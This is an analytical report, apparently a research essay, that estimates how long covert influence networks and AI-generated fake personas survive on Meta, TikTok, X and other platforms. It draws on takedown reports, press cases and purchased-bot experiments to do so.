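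The network lasted at least 117 days, from 4 November to 1 March. Its maximum lifetime is harder to determine, because a comment on an election proves that an account existed by then but not how long it had existed. If the New York comments were the network's first activity and came no earlier than January 2025, several months before the party primaries, the network lasted at most 515 days. Without that assumption, the evidence sets no upper limit.

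The lower limit applies only to the New York cluster on Facebook. The French brands may have been weeks old when Meta removed them. A further operation in Africa, which Meta told Reuters was the work of the same network, began in January 2026 and ran for 14 weeks, according to undated documents that Reuters saw. If Meta's takedown ended that operation, the African accounts lasted about 98 days. If the contract ran out first, the accounts may have stayed online for some time afterwards. The network's accounts therefore probably had several quite different ages, so a single lifetime would not fit all 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts.

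The evidence also gives a rough limit on response time. In March, Al-Monitor (2026) carried an AFP report on French suspicions of foreign interference, which said that *Le Monde* had already linked a smear blog to fake accounts on X. The blog was no longer accessible by then, though AFP didn't say who had taken it down. If that publicity counts as notice to Meta, the company took between zero and three months to act. franceinfo's *Faux sites, accusations trompeuses contre des candidats* (2026) notes that three candidates of the left-wing party La France insoumise had been targets. The important question for them was whether the accounts came down before the vote, which neither Meta nor the press has settled.

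### Dating the Burke Institute personas

The Russian network with about 200 followers promoted an invented think tank, the "International Burke Institute", through the AI-generated analysts and journalists described earlier as full-stack synthetic personas. OpenAI tipped off Meta about the network, and both companies published reports on it in August 2026. Even together, the two reports give poor dates for the operation.

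OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the institute's website was registered in February 2025. OpenAI reviewed a sample of 36 articles on the site dated between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. Personas who claim to work for an institute are unlikely to be much older than the institute, so February 2025 is a reasonable earliest start date for them. Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026) describes leaked documents in which the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm, planned influence operations as early as 2024, but plans alone are no reason to date the Instagram accounts any earlier.

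JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* (2026) had covered Meta's report by 29 August 2026, so the personas were removed no later than that date. Counting from 1 February 2025, they stayed online for at most 574 days, or about 19 months.

The reports give no useful lower limit on how long the Instagram personas were online. Neither company mentions a dated post by any of them, so an operator could in principle have opened the accounts only a week before Meta removed them. OpenAI was still looking at the institute's website on 17 July, which is weak evidence that Meta removed the accounts late in the possible range, but OpenAI may have passed on its tip long before it finished its own work.

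Each of the two cases gives only one limit on the accounts' age. If accounts commented on an event, they existed by that date, which gives a minimum age. The founding date of something they were created to promote gives a maximum age. To estimate a range for any network, a researcher needs both kinds of evidence about the same accounts, which company reports rarely provide.

The institute's website stayed online after its supposed analysts were removed. Fortune (2026) found it still online on 27 August, after OpenAI's ban. In October, Šlerka said it still listed a Czech vice rector, Radim Polčák, who had never heard of the institute until a journalist contacted him.

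### Followers as a substitute for time

Nearly every entry gives a follower count, which could serve as a rough measure of a network's age because accounts gain followers over time. If all networks gained followers at the same steady rate, dividing a network's total by that rate would give its age, and a network with 79,400 followers would be far older than one with 200.

The three networks with known start dates show that estimating a network's age from its follower count can be badly wrong. The Iranian network that targeted Azerbaijan was by far the oldest but had the fewest Page followers. It gained at most about 1,150 followers a month across Pages and Instagram, while the Russian network that targeted some 20 countries gained at least 22,900 a month. A researcher who applied the Russian network's rate to the Iranian one would have estimated that the Iranian network was under two months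 old, when it was at least 33 months old.

Ads are one reason follower counts are a poor guide to how long a network stayed online. An operator who buys ads can gain as many followers in a week as another gains in a year, and in these three cases Page followers rise with ad spending, not with age. Correcting for spending doesn't make the method reliable, however. The Romanian network of May 2025 spent about $177,000 and ended with 18,300 Page followers, according to Meta. The French and Spanish network of August 2026 spent about $21,400, roughly an eighth as much, and had 184,200 followers, about ten times as many.

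Followers may also be fake, or at least not the audience the operators wanted. The Iranian network that commented on the Olympics had 44,000 Page followers and 63,000 on Instagram when Meta said the network had not built an authentic audience. Meta doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Other followers joined before the persona was in place. The Russian operators who targeted Hungary created some Pages months in advance, posted ordinary news on them, and then renamed them all at once shortly before the campaign. The French and Spanish network ran patriotic ads without political content to attract real people, and only later put political posts in their feeds. In both cases, Meta's follower count combines people who followed a news or patriotic page with people who followed after it was renamed or began posting about politics.

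Estimates also depend on which platform they are based on. The Burke Institute operation had roughly 200 followers on Facebook Pages and 200 on Instagram, while OpenAI found that its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. Anyone using only Meta's figures would have badly underestimated the operation's age or success.

A follower count is better evidence of exposure, or how many people an account could reach before its removal, than of survival time. But Meta reports how many users followed at least one account in the network, not how many followed each account. Dividing the Israel-based network's 248,000 Instagram followers by its 1,044 accounts gives an average of about 238. However, the operators used clusters of automated accounts to boost a smaller set of main ones, so the average probably describes neither group.

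### Operators who come back

The lifetime of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that spreads crude ads, depends almost entirely on whether one measures the campaign or its individual ads. Meta first reported on the campaign in 2022 and saw it resume its usual work in France and Germany in late May 2026, so it has lasted about four years, and no takedown has ended it. Meta says its automated systems typically block the ads before anyone sees them, so a study of the ads alone would find near-instant enforcement.

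Doppelganger's halt from late January to March 2026 looks like a chance to measure how long a removed operator takes to return. Meta says the gap was more than a month, and it was at most ten weeks if "late January" means after the 20th.

But Meta doesn't say that it caused the halt. The operators came back with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Around the same time, the organisations behind Doppelganger were starting several other campaigns. The operators may have paused to plan or because a contract ended. If so, the gap can't be used to measure deterrence, and counting the return as recidivism would credit Meta with a takedown that never happened. It is safer to treat the activity as one continuous operation with a quiet period.

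Deciding whether an operation is new can be just as hard. Meta attributes two further networks to ANO Dialog, a state-linked Russian organisation that has used the same contractor as Doppelganger. One had 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts, and supported a party in Armenia's June 2026 election with personas such as a 25-year-old in Berlin called Ani. The other had 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, and mixed opinion polls with propaganda in Moldova, the US and elsewhere. Their survival time is measured from their first posts if they are new operations, but from 2022 or earlier if they are Doppelganger's people trying something else.

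The number of times removed networks returned is also unknown. Meta says it removed "multiple clusters" linked to the Social Design Agency under its rules against recidivism, but describes only one, with 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts. In its March 2026 report, Meta had said it aims to report comprehensively on networks engaged in coordinated inauthentic behavior.

Operators who return after a real takedown often behave differently. The Iranian network with the political scientist and cartoonist personas tried to get back onto Instagram soon after its removal. Meta reports that some of the new accounts did little except comment, with hardly any original posts or invented biographies, while others sat dormant. Automated systems removed some and investigators removed the rest. These throwaway accounts are probably easier to catch, so it makes sense to time them separately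 from the original personas.

In Africa, the operators replaced people as well as accounts. Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages run by local freelancers, probably for clients in Russia. The Pages had about 621,400 followers, and the network had spent $107,300 on ads. The propaganda hardly stopped for readers in Mali or Nigeria, because the freelancers repeatedly came back after removals, often with fake accounts and similar brands. When Meta removed one social media manager for good, the clients quickly hired another.

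A network's return after a takedown can help date its accounts. Meta linked the Chinese network in its May 2025 report to two earlier operations, the later of which it had covered in its report for the last quarter of 2023. If the same operators started over with new accounts after that removal, the accounts Meta found in early 2025 were at most 18 months old. The network's posts could not have established this maximum age. The limit does not hold if some accounts survived the earlier takedown unnoticed.

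### What one company's report can reveal about another

OpenAI publishes less than Meta about the size of an operation. In the Burke Institute case, it says it "recently banned a cluster" of ChatGPT accounts, without giving a number or a date. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also refers to a cluster when it describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres. But OpenAI did give the month the operators registered the Burke Institute's website, the dates of sampled articles and the day it checked the site. These incidental details are more useful for dating the operation than anything in Meta's entry.

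OpenAI's ban cuts operators off from a tool for writing posts but does not remove the personas' social media accounts. If a company that makes AI models acts before the platforms do, its ban date is at best the date the platforms received an early warning.

The two companies also saw different parts of the operation. OpenAI found the institute's promotional posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Meta found accounts on Facebook and Instagram and also listed Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Only three of the eight services appear on both lists, and OpenAI's doesn't include the elaborate Instagram personas. A researcher who wants to know when a persona disappeared from every service would have to check all eight, and perhaps others that neither company noticed.

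Survival times can differ greatly between companies. Meta believes that the Iranian operation with the political scientist began in 2024 on X, where dozens of linked personas posing as Americans shared one another's posts. It later spread to Instagram, where Meta removed it in the last quarter of 2025, saying that it had caught it early. The operators had therefore kept personas running on X for at least nine months before Meta acted, and Meta's report gives no sign that X had stopped them.

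Meta's reports can also provide a firm date of notice for platforms that Meta does not own, which they lack for Facebook and Instagram. The appendix to the May 2025 report listed the addresses of accounts that the Romanian network ran elsewhere: six on X, five on TikTok and two YouTube channels. From the day it was published, X, TikTok and Google each had a public list of accounts that a competitor had tied to a covert operation. Anyone who checked the addresses weekly from then on could have measured how long each company took to act.

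Such a test measures only response time, because the accounts had already been online for an unknown time when Meta named them. It also has to separate suspensions from deletions, because operators can read the list and delete their own accounts. The test works only across companies, because Meta doesn't publish a list of personas that it has removed from Instagram but not yet from Facebook. Anyone studying that gap has to find the personas first and watch both accounts.

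## Timing single personas from public records

Journalists and independent researchers usually follow one persona or a few, so they can supply the dates that Meta's reports leave out. Four dates are enough to time an account: its first post, the last day anyone saw it online, the day someone outside the company first told the company about it, and the day someone found it missing.

An account's first post is easy to find while the account is up, but an earlier owner may have posted it. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* describes a pro-Russian network in which some accounts had posted family pictures before autumn 2024 and then switched to propaganda. DFRLab, a lab that investigates influence campaigns, suspects that the operators had hijacked or repurposed these accounts. For such accounts, the persona's time online should be measured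 from the switch to propaganda.

Sometimes the operator supplies the start date. A 22-year-old medical student in India, whom KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* calls Sam, invented a Trump-supporting nurse named Emily Hart and began posting as her in January 2026. He says she reached 1,000 Instagram followers in three weeks and about 15,000 a week later. Instagram took the profile down in February for fraudulent activity, according to NDTV. If Sam remembers correctly, the profile lasted between 28 and 58 days. He may be exaggerating how fast she gained followers, in which case the minimum should be higher.

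Saved copies matter because a takedown usually removes the evidence along with the account. Tuquero (2026), in an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact on AI-made videos of weeping American soldiers, listed archived copies of several accounts, accessed on 15 April 2026. The accounts that PolitiFact had asked the platforms about were unavailable by that day. If a researcher contacts the company before saving the pages, they may be gone before they can be archived.

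Reporters seldom print the date they first wrote to the company. Readers then have to count its response time from the publication date, which usually comes later, so the result is a minimum.

### Jessica Foster on Instagram

"Jessica Foster" was an invented US soldier whose AI-generated photos and videos showed her beside fighter jets, Donald Trump and Lionel Messi. Her Instagram profile sent followers to a subscription page that sold pictures of feet. Diaz (2026) reported on 11 March that she had a million followers, in *Post-truth and beyond*, which first appeared in Fast Company. The account carried no AI label. An Army spokeswoman told The Washington Post that officials could find no record of her, according to the Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*.

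So many outlets covered her that a reader can check the dates against one another:

| Event | Date | Days before removal |
|---|---|---|
| First video on the account | 27 November 2025 | 112 |
| Day the profile "went live", according to Fast Company | 14 December 2025 | 95 |
| Coverage in Spanish sports media | 8 March 2026 or earlier | 11 or more |
| Fast Company's article | 11 March | 8 |
| Indicator's article, after it had sent Meta the account | 13 March | 6 |
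| New photo, after the Post asked for comment | 18 March | 1 |
| Removal | 19 March | 0 |

The press disagreed about how long she had been online. Diaz wrote that she had gained her million followers in "just three months", while the Post reported on 20 March that she had begun posting four months earlier. The two articles appeared nine days apart, which explains part of the difference. They also used different start dates. Diaz counted from 14 December, and the Post counted from a video the account posted on Thanksgiving, 27 November. From those dates to publication, Diaz's period is 87 days and the Post's is 113, or about three and three-quarter months.

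The November date is better supported. The Daily Beast relied partly on Fast Company for its story but still wrote that the account began posting in November, and its description of the first post matches the Thanksgiving video in the Post. If that video was on the same account, the account existed before 14 December. Diaz doesn't explain where the December date came from. The operator may have renamed the account that day or temporarily hidden its older posts, but that is a guess.

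AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) records the same conflict and also uses 27 November, because under the database's guide, editors date an incident from the first harm. The entry helps identify the disagreement, but it isn't additional evidence for the date.

La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026) dates the account's disappearance to Thursday 19 March, the day after the operator posted a photo of Foster on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. The date is second-hand, since La Sicilia drew on the Post and the Italian news agency ANSA, but it can't be far wrong. The account was posting on 18 March and La Sicilia reported it gone on 22 March, so it lasted between 111 and 115 days even if the stated date is ignored.

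Outsiders often can't tell whether a platform removed an account or its operator deleted it. In this case, according to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*, Meta confirmed that Instagram had removed the account for violating its policies, though that doesn't establish which policy Foster had broken.

### Six days or 112

Foster's time to takedown was 112 days, while Meta's response time was about a week. Silverman and Mantzarlis had sent Meta her account and nine others by 13 March, and a spokesperson had said the company would review them. This is the earliest documented notice to Meta. Meta removed the account six days after the article appeared, so its response time was somewhat longer than six days, depending on when the email went out.

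Meta's response time depends on what counts as notice. Diaz had come across Foster the week before writing, in Spanish sports media coverage of her fake photo from a White House reception for Messi's team, so Foster was in the news by 8 March at the latest. If that coverage counts, Meta took at least 11 days, but if only the Post's enquiry counts, it may have taken a day or two. Some commenters under Foster's posts had also called her AI, and veterans had pointed out that the name tape on her uniform showed her first name, while the Army uses last names. Nobody has reported whether any of them used Instagram's reporting tool.

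The first documented notice of Foster came after 106 days, about 95% of her time online. The record doesn't show whether Meta had noticed her earlier. Meta may have identified the account in January and decided to leave it alone, or put it in a queue. The company could therefore have taken anywhere from a few minutes to 112 days to detect her.

Ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the last six days. About two weeks before the 13 March article, Indicator asked Meta about a first set of AI influencers who posed with celebrities. Meta removed those that had posted such photos and left up many other synthetic influencers that had merely failed to label themselves. Foster's photos with Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo put her in the category Meta had already decided to remove.

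### Where Foster went next

After the Instagram account ended on 19 March, the persona stayed online on OnlyFans, the subscription site that her profile had linked to. OnlyFans told Silverman and Mantzarlis that an ID-verified creator owned the page. They subscribed and found pictures that seemed to show a real woman with her face hidden, so the operation was probably part synthetic and part human. A week later OnlyFans told the Post that it had removed the page for breaking its rules, which require every creator to be a verified adult. NDTV says more directly that the creator had not been verified. OnlyFans's two statements are hard to reconcile, which is a good reason to trust a company's confirmation that an account is gone more than its explanation.

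The operator then moved to Fanvue, which permits AI models. Foster's Instagram profile already linked to Fanvue when the Post described the profile, so OnlyFans probably acted shortly before Instagram did. Her Fanvue page drew more than 10,000 likes within days, and The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions no action against it.

After the takedown, other accounts posted the same AI-generated images, according to NDTV. The images alone don't show whether Foster's operator ran these accounts, which would make them recidivism, or whether strangers had saved the pictures and started new operations. Imitation had started before the takedown. Sam told KQED that he got the idea for Emily Hart from an AI-generated blonde soldier who posted pictures with Trump. He didn't name the account, though the description fits Foster.

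### Lists of accounts, and what became of them

One persona can show how to separate the two clocks, but calculating a rate requires a list of accounts with a known number at the start and a known number gone at the end. Among AI-made personas, Indicator's list of ten and PolitiFact's soldier accounts come closest. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) has a much longer list, made up of TikTok accounts that impersonated political parties or candidates around five elections. These accounts are not synthetic personas in the strict sense, but they also test whether a platform acts on an outside report about false identity.

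| Source | Accounts at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Silverman and Mantzarlis | 10 on Instagram, nearly 3 million followers | 1 gone by 13 March 2026; Foster gone on 19 March |
| Tuquero | At least 11 on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, more than 174,000 followers | Those PolitiFact asked about were gone by 15 April 2026 |
| Democracy Reporting International | 735 on TikTok | 78.9% removed after reports |
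| DFRLab | 116 on Facebook, 79 on TikTok, 17 on Instagram | No removal rate; one fake news channel gone from Facebook |

The number of removals on Indicator's list depends on the day of the check. On 13 March, Meta had removed one of the ten accounts, which looks like indifference. Foster was still posting five days later but was gone by 19 March, which brings the total to at least two. The other eight may have been removed within hours of the check or may still be up, so their lifetimes are censored at 13 March.

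A dispute between Meta and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, also involved the period over which removals were counted. The ADL had reported accounts and posts that glorified terrorist groups. Meta told Jewish Insider (2026) that it had removed more than two-thirds of them before the ADL published its findings. The ADL replied that its figures covered platform responses within two weeks of each report. Both could be right, because Meta may have removed some of the accounts and posts after the two weeks but before publication. Removal rates can't be compared unless their time windows are stated.

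The 78.9% figure has the same problem. It represents about 580 accounts removed and 155 not removed, which is solid evidence on whether TikTok acts when an established organisation complains. But the figure would be the same whether TikTok took an hour or three months to remove each account. That difference is crucial in an election, because an account that impersonates a candidate has had most of its effect by polling day.

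PolitiFact's list is smaller and much better dated. PolitiFact contacted Meta, YouTube and TikTok, and each company gave a different reason for acting. TikTok cited its ban on misleading AI content about matters such as an active conflict, YouTube cited its spam rules, and Facebook cited only "its policies". According to Tuquero, some of the accounts had opened around the start of the Iran war on 28 February, so they were about 46 days old when they disappeared. PolitiFact doesn't say how many of the 11 accounts this applies to, or whether it asked the companies about all of them. Many of the accounts also showed different weeping soldiers reciting the same lines, which made them closer to themed video channels than to single invented people.

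The network that DFRLab studied, by contrast, was still posting on 6 June 2025, when the count of its posts ended. It had been active since December 2024, so it had lasted between 157 and 187 days by then. Its accounts used AI-made profile pictures, video presenters and Romanian-sounding names, and had drawn at least 16 million views. DFRLab counted at least 215 accounts in total, slightly more than the sum of the three platform counts.

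Facebook appears to have removed one part of the network, a fake news channel called ono.news, in under four months. The channel seems to have grown out of a Facebook persona named Gabriel Matei. Its first Facebook posts date from May 2025, and it appeared to be gone from the platform by the time DFRLab published in August. Its TikTok and Telegram accounts were still active. DFRLab set out to describe what the network posted and didn't report checking every account for removal, so the one removal it noted among more than 200 accounts doesn't show a removal rate of under one percent.

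### How the lists were made

Journalists choose personas that have succeeded, so their lists leave out those that platforms removed quickly. If Instagram had removed Foster on her twentieth day, Spanish newspapers would not have covered her photo with Messi. Her 112 days online show only that an account with a million followers and obvious visual mistakes could last that long.

Researchers with official data face a milder version of the same problem. Meta's Content Library, its database for approved researchers, covers only accounts with at least 1,000 followers. DFRLab found 55 of the network's accounts there, but had to find another 66 by other means because they were below the threshold. It suggests that staying small might be a deliberate way to avoid detection. A study that relied on the library alone would have missed more than half of those accounts, the ones least likely to attract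 a journalist.

PolitiFact's list is less skewed toward successful accounts, with average views ranging from 628 for the least watched account to 465,127 for the most watched. But the list came from a search for fake soldiers during a war, so its accounts are probably younger than average, because many operators would have opened them to exploit the news.

### What a press enquiry changes

A second defect of journalists' lists is that reporting on a persona often prompts the platform to remove it, which ends the lifetime being measured. Facebook's spokesperson came close to confirming this by saying that the company had removed the accounts PolitiFact flagged, and TikTok's said much the same. Meta also took down a network of AI-generated women on Instagram, whose clothes carried the logo of the gambling site 1win, after Indicator reported on it.

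Those cases don't show whether the press matters in itself or only because it tells the company something it didn't know. At Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell their work, Indicator used the site's own reporting tool to send five reports about a profile whose biography credited the music to Suno, an AI music generator. Bandcamp removed the profile only after Indicator asked for comment. The company already had the information, so the enquiry must have changed either who looked at it or how much they cared. This was one profile on a music site, and the musician wasn't posing as anybody, so it doesn't show that Instagram's reporting tool works just as badly.

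With Foster there is only the timing. One can ask how likely it is that Meta would have removed her that week anyway. Suppose it had the same chance p of removing her on each day. She survived 106 days before Indicator's article, and a value of p that would let only one account in twenty last so long is:

(1 − p)^106 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.028

Even with a daily chance that high, the probability of a removal in the next six days is:

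1 − (1 − p)^6 ≈ 0.16

So a coincidence looks fairly unlikely. But the calculation assumes that Foster was an account picked at random, and she became famous because her account survived. If operators opened 1,000 personas and Meta removed 5% of those remaining each day, about four would still be up after 106 days, and reporters would write about those four. Each would then have a 26% chance of removal in the following six days, even without press enquiries. The timing is decent evidence that the enquiries mattered to Foster's removal, but much weaker evidence than the companies' own statements to PolitiFact.

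Journalists did not prompt every removal. Instagram removed Emily Hart in February, before WIRED exposed the scheme, but her Facebook account came down only after that report. TikTok also acted on most of the reports it received from Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group. A press enquiry doesn't guarantee quick removal, as the nine accounts still online on 13 March show.

If press enquiries do speed up removal, response times taken from news stories make platforms look faster than they usually are. A reader who reports a fake soldier through the app shouldn't expect the same-day action that some of PolitiFact's accounts might suggest. Those times show how a company responds to a journalist who is about to publish, which is useful to know but rarely what people want the figure for.

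### Counting a removal that a journalist caused

Researchers who want to know how long personas last when nobody writes to the company can partly correct for press enquiries by ending observation of an account at the first enquiry and recording it as still online at that age. The data would then show that Foster's account survived at least 106 days and would leave out its removal on day 112.

The choice can change the answer a great deal. Take Foster and Emily Hart's Instagram profile, and give Hart 43 days, the middle of her possible range. If both count as removals, there are two removals in 155 account-days. If Foster leaves observation on day 106, there is one removal in 149:

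| Treatment of Foster | Removals | Account-days | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed on day 112 | 2 | 155 | 54 days |
| Left observation on day 106 | 1 | 149 | 103 days |

Two personas are too few to estimate a half-life, so neither figure should be quoted as one. Even two hundred would not give a reliable estimate if reporters had asked about half of them.

The remedy relies on the usual assumption that censored accounts would have faced the same risk of removal as the rest. Press enquiries may well break this assumption. Popular personas might face a higher risk because more users see and report them, or a lower risk because their operators are more careful. The published cases don't show which.

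An experiment could directly measure how a press enquiry affects removal. A newsroom or research group would collect, say, 60 live personas, save a copy of each, and record each account's permanent number. It would then report all 60 on random dates over six weeks, half through the app's reporting tool and half through the press office. Accounts not yet reported would serve as a comparison for those already reported. Daily checks would give the removal rate before any notice, after a user report and after a press enquiry.

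The drawback is that some personas would go on deceiving people for up to six weeks after the researchers found them. A group that monitors elections could hardly accept that in the final days of a campaign. The objection is weaker for AI influencers who sell pictures, and newsrooms already hold lists of accounts for days or weeks while they prepare a story.

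## Testing platforms with purchased fake accounts

Journalists and companies study fake accounts that somebody has already found, and long-lived accounts are easier to find. Suppose operators open 100 fake accounts on a platform every day, half of which last one day and half 99 days. On any given day, 50 short-lived and 4,950 long-lived accounts are online. A researcher searching the platform would conclude that 99% of fakes last for months, when only half of those opened do.

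Researchers can avoid this error by listing accounts before knowing which will disappear. They record every account on the day it breaks a platform rule, then check after a fixed time which are still online, so accounts that disappear within days count as much as those that stay up.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command, has run such a test six times since 2019. It buys fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers for its own harmless posts. The researchers know which accounts are fake because they paid for the activity.

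### The 2025 experiment

From September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 non-political posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and VKontakte, a Russian social network. They posted from 28 accounts of their own, four on each platform, and ordered engagement from ten sellers. The orders brought 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and the team identified 30,011 different accounts behind them. The team checked the engagement after four weeks and the accounts after five.

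The report lists the cost of the main order as 252 euros, but it gives the same total for a separate test with paid ads, whose two parts cost 130 and 121 euros. The main order's price is therefore uncertain, though it was clearly small. The team's ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers came to about $230.

The table shows the percentage of identified accounts that had gone by the end of each round. The 2022 and 2024 rounds lasted four weeks, and the 2025 round lasted five.

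| Platform | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71 | 50 | 2 | 96 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 55 | 26 | 50 | 82 |
| YouTube | 0 | 0 | 2 | 55 |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | 55 |
| Facebook | 4 | 1 | 25 | 39 |
| Instagram | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| TikTok | 2 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

Facebook removed a much larger share than Instagram in 2025, but Instagram did slightly better in 2021 and 2022, when both did badly. In three years, Facebook's share rose from 1% to 39% and Instagram's from 6% to 22%. The test compares two sets of bots and doesn't follow one operator across both platforms, so it can show that the outcomes differ but not why.

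The report's main figure, an average removal rate of 50.4%, is the unweighted mean of seven platforms' rates. It depends on VKontakte, whose rate rose from 2% to 96% in a year for reasons the researchers could not determine. Without VKontakte, the average is 42.8%. The average for the five other platforms that also took part in 2024 rose from 18% that year to 40.4% in 2025, although the extra week accounts for a little of the increase.

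The 2025 report also makes earlier years look worse by giving average removal rates of about 20%, 14% and 13% for 2021, 2022 and 2024. The 2024 edition, also by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, gave 25%, 16% and 15%. Adding up the rates for the six platforms tested in those years and dividing by seven produces the lower figures, as if Bluesky had taken part and removed nothing.

The report also gives two figures for the share of fake accounts X removed, about half in the summary and 82% in the body. The summary places the experiment two and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which was right for the 2024 edition but is a year out of date for this one. The editors probably carried the passage over from 2024, so 82% is the better figure.

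### Half-lives from a single check

One can turn each removal rate into a half-life with the constant-rate formula given earlier, using the share still online after 35 days:

Facebook: λ = −ln(0.61) / 35 ≈ 0.0141 per day, so the half-life is about 49 days

Instagram: λ = −ln(0.78) / 35 ≈ 0.0071 per day, so the half-life is about 98 days

By this estimate, a purchased bot lasts twice as long on Instagram as on Facebook. The centre itself used half-lives in its report on the 2021 round, *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022*. Bay, Fredheim and colleagues (2022) measured how long half of the identified accounts took to disappear, and found that only Twitter had shortened that time consistently from year to year.

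The half-lives for Facebook and Instagram are extrapolations, because most accounts there were still online when the team stopped checking. These estimates depend entirely on what one assumes about the following weeks. On VKontakte, X, YouTube and Bluesky, more than half of the accounts were gone by day 35, so the true median must be shorter than that.

To see how much the assumption matters, one can use a curve in which the removal rate changes with time:

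S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k = 1 gives the constant rate. With k = 0.5 the rate falls over time, and with k = 2 it rises. All three curves can pass through the single observation at day 35, but they give very different half-lives:

| Platform | Rising rate (k = 2) | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 41 days | 49 days | 69 days |
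| Instagram | 58 days | 98 days | 272 days |

### What happened when the team reported accounts

A second part of the experiment helps to choose between these curves. Five weeks after the purchase, the team reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms and checked them again five days later. No platform had removed more than a quarter of them. Facebook removed the largest share, X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. PPC Land gives approximate figures for the other platforms, but it wrongly says the accounts were checked five weeks after they were reported.

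If removal rates were constant, some of these accounts would have disappeared within five days even without a report. The table compares that expected share with the actual share.

| Platform | Half-life at a constant rate | Expected to disappear in any five days | Removed within five days of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 8 days | 37% | 2% |
| X | 14 days | 22% | 2.5% |
| YouTube | 30 days | 11% | about 8% |
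| Bluesky | 30 days | 11% | 23% |
| Facebook | 49 days | 7% | about 25% |
| Instagram | 98 days | 3% | about 5% |
| TikTok | 594 days | 0.6% | about 7% |

A constant removal rate predicts removals on X and VKontakte poorly. At that rate, X would have removed more than a fifth of the sample in those five days without any reports, but it removed only one in forty even with them. Its systems had probably caught the bots they could recognise in the first weeks, leaving those they could not. A bot that survives its first month on X may therefore last a long time, although the half-life for all bots there is short.

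On Facebook, TikTok and Bluesky, accounts disappeared faster than the constant rate predicts, which suggests that the reports had some effect. Instagram's 5% is barely above the expected 3%. This is weak evidence that user reports count for more on Facebook than on Instagram, because the team had no comparison group of similar, unreported accounts. The report also doesn't give the sample size. In the 2022 round it was 150 accounts per platform, and at that size, Instagram's result would be seven or eight accounts instead of the expected five.

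The researchers conclude that platforms rely more on their own detection than on user reports. That fits X and VKontakte well but Facebook less well, since Facebook removed about a quarter of the reported accounts in five days, after taking five weeks to remove 39% of the full set.

Reporting fake accounts led to far fewer removals in earlier years. In *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook removed 3% of the reported accounts within five days and that Instagram, YouTube and Twitter removed none. Platforms told the researchers that they tend to wait until an account has received a certain number of complaints, so a single report may do little at first.

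The 2024 edition rechecked the accounts reported in 2022 nearly two years later. Between 54% and 67% of those on Facebook, Instagram and VKontakte were still active, compared with 11.3% on X and 82% to 95% on YouTube and TikTok. Instagram had removed 6% of its bots in the first four weeks of the 2022 round. If it had kept removing them at that rate, only about a fifth would have been left by 2024. Instagram's removal rate therefore seems to fall as accounts age too, so 98 days is probably too short an estimate for the 2025 bots, unless Instagram has since become better at catching old accounts.

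### Ages, sellers and samples

The half-lives start from the known date on which an account began working for the centre. They leave out the time the account had already been active, and nobody outside the seller's business knows how long that was.

The platforms had also had a chance to remove these bots before the centre bought their services, and some used it more than others. Facebook immediately suspended the accounts that the team created automatically, whereas automatic registration still worked on Instagram. In 2022, Facebook had blocked some sign-ups that used false personal details, but Instagram accepted the same details, which Fredheim and colleagues took as a sign of poor coordination within Meta. Sellers' prices fit this pattern, as a fake Facebook account cost 8.6 euro cents in 2025 and an Instagram one 0.8.

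Facebook bots that reach a customer have therefore passed a stricter check than Instagram bots. If that check removes the crudest fakes, the Facebook sample was harder to detect, yet Facebook still removed more of it. The full difference in detection between the two platforms may then be larger than the gap between their removal rates, 39% for Facebook and 22% for Instagram.

The number of accounts on each platform also matters, but the 2025 report gives only the total. In 2022 the team tracked 1,385 accounts on Twitter, 1,132 on Instagram and 1,001 on Facebook, but just 190 on TikTok and 183 on YouTube, where it could see only the accounts that left comments. Sellers charge more for comments than for likes because comments take more labour, so the YouTube and TikTok samples probably contained a different type of bot.

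If the 2025 Facebook sample had 1,000 accounts and each was removed or missed independently, the true removal rate would probably lie between 36% and 42%, and the half-life between about 45 and 54 days. But the accounts came from ten sellers, and Facebook may well have caught or missed each seller's stock as a whole. In that extreme case, the sample amounts to ten observations, so the removal rate could be anywhere from 9% to 69% and the half-life anywhere from three weeks to more than eight months. The truth presumably lies between the two cases, but the report doesn't break the results down by seller, which would show where.

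The team checked whether each account was still available, so an account that its seller had deleted or renamed would look like one the platform had removed. Sellers have little reason to delete working accounts, but they might delete ones that a platform had restricted.

### Engagement that outlives the account

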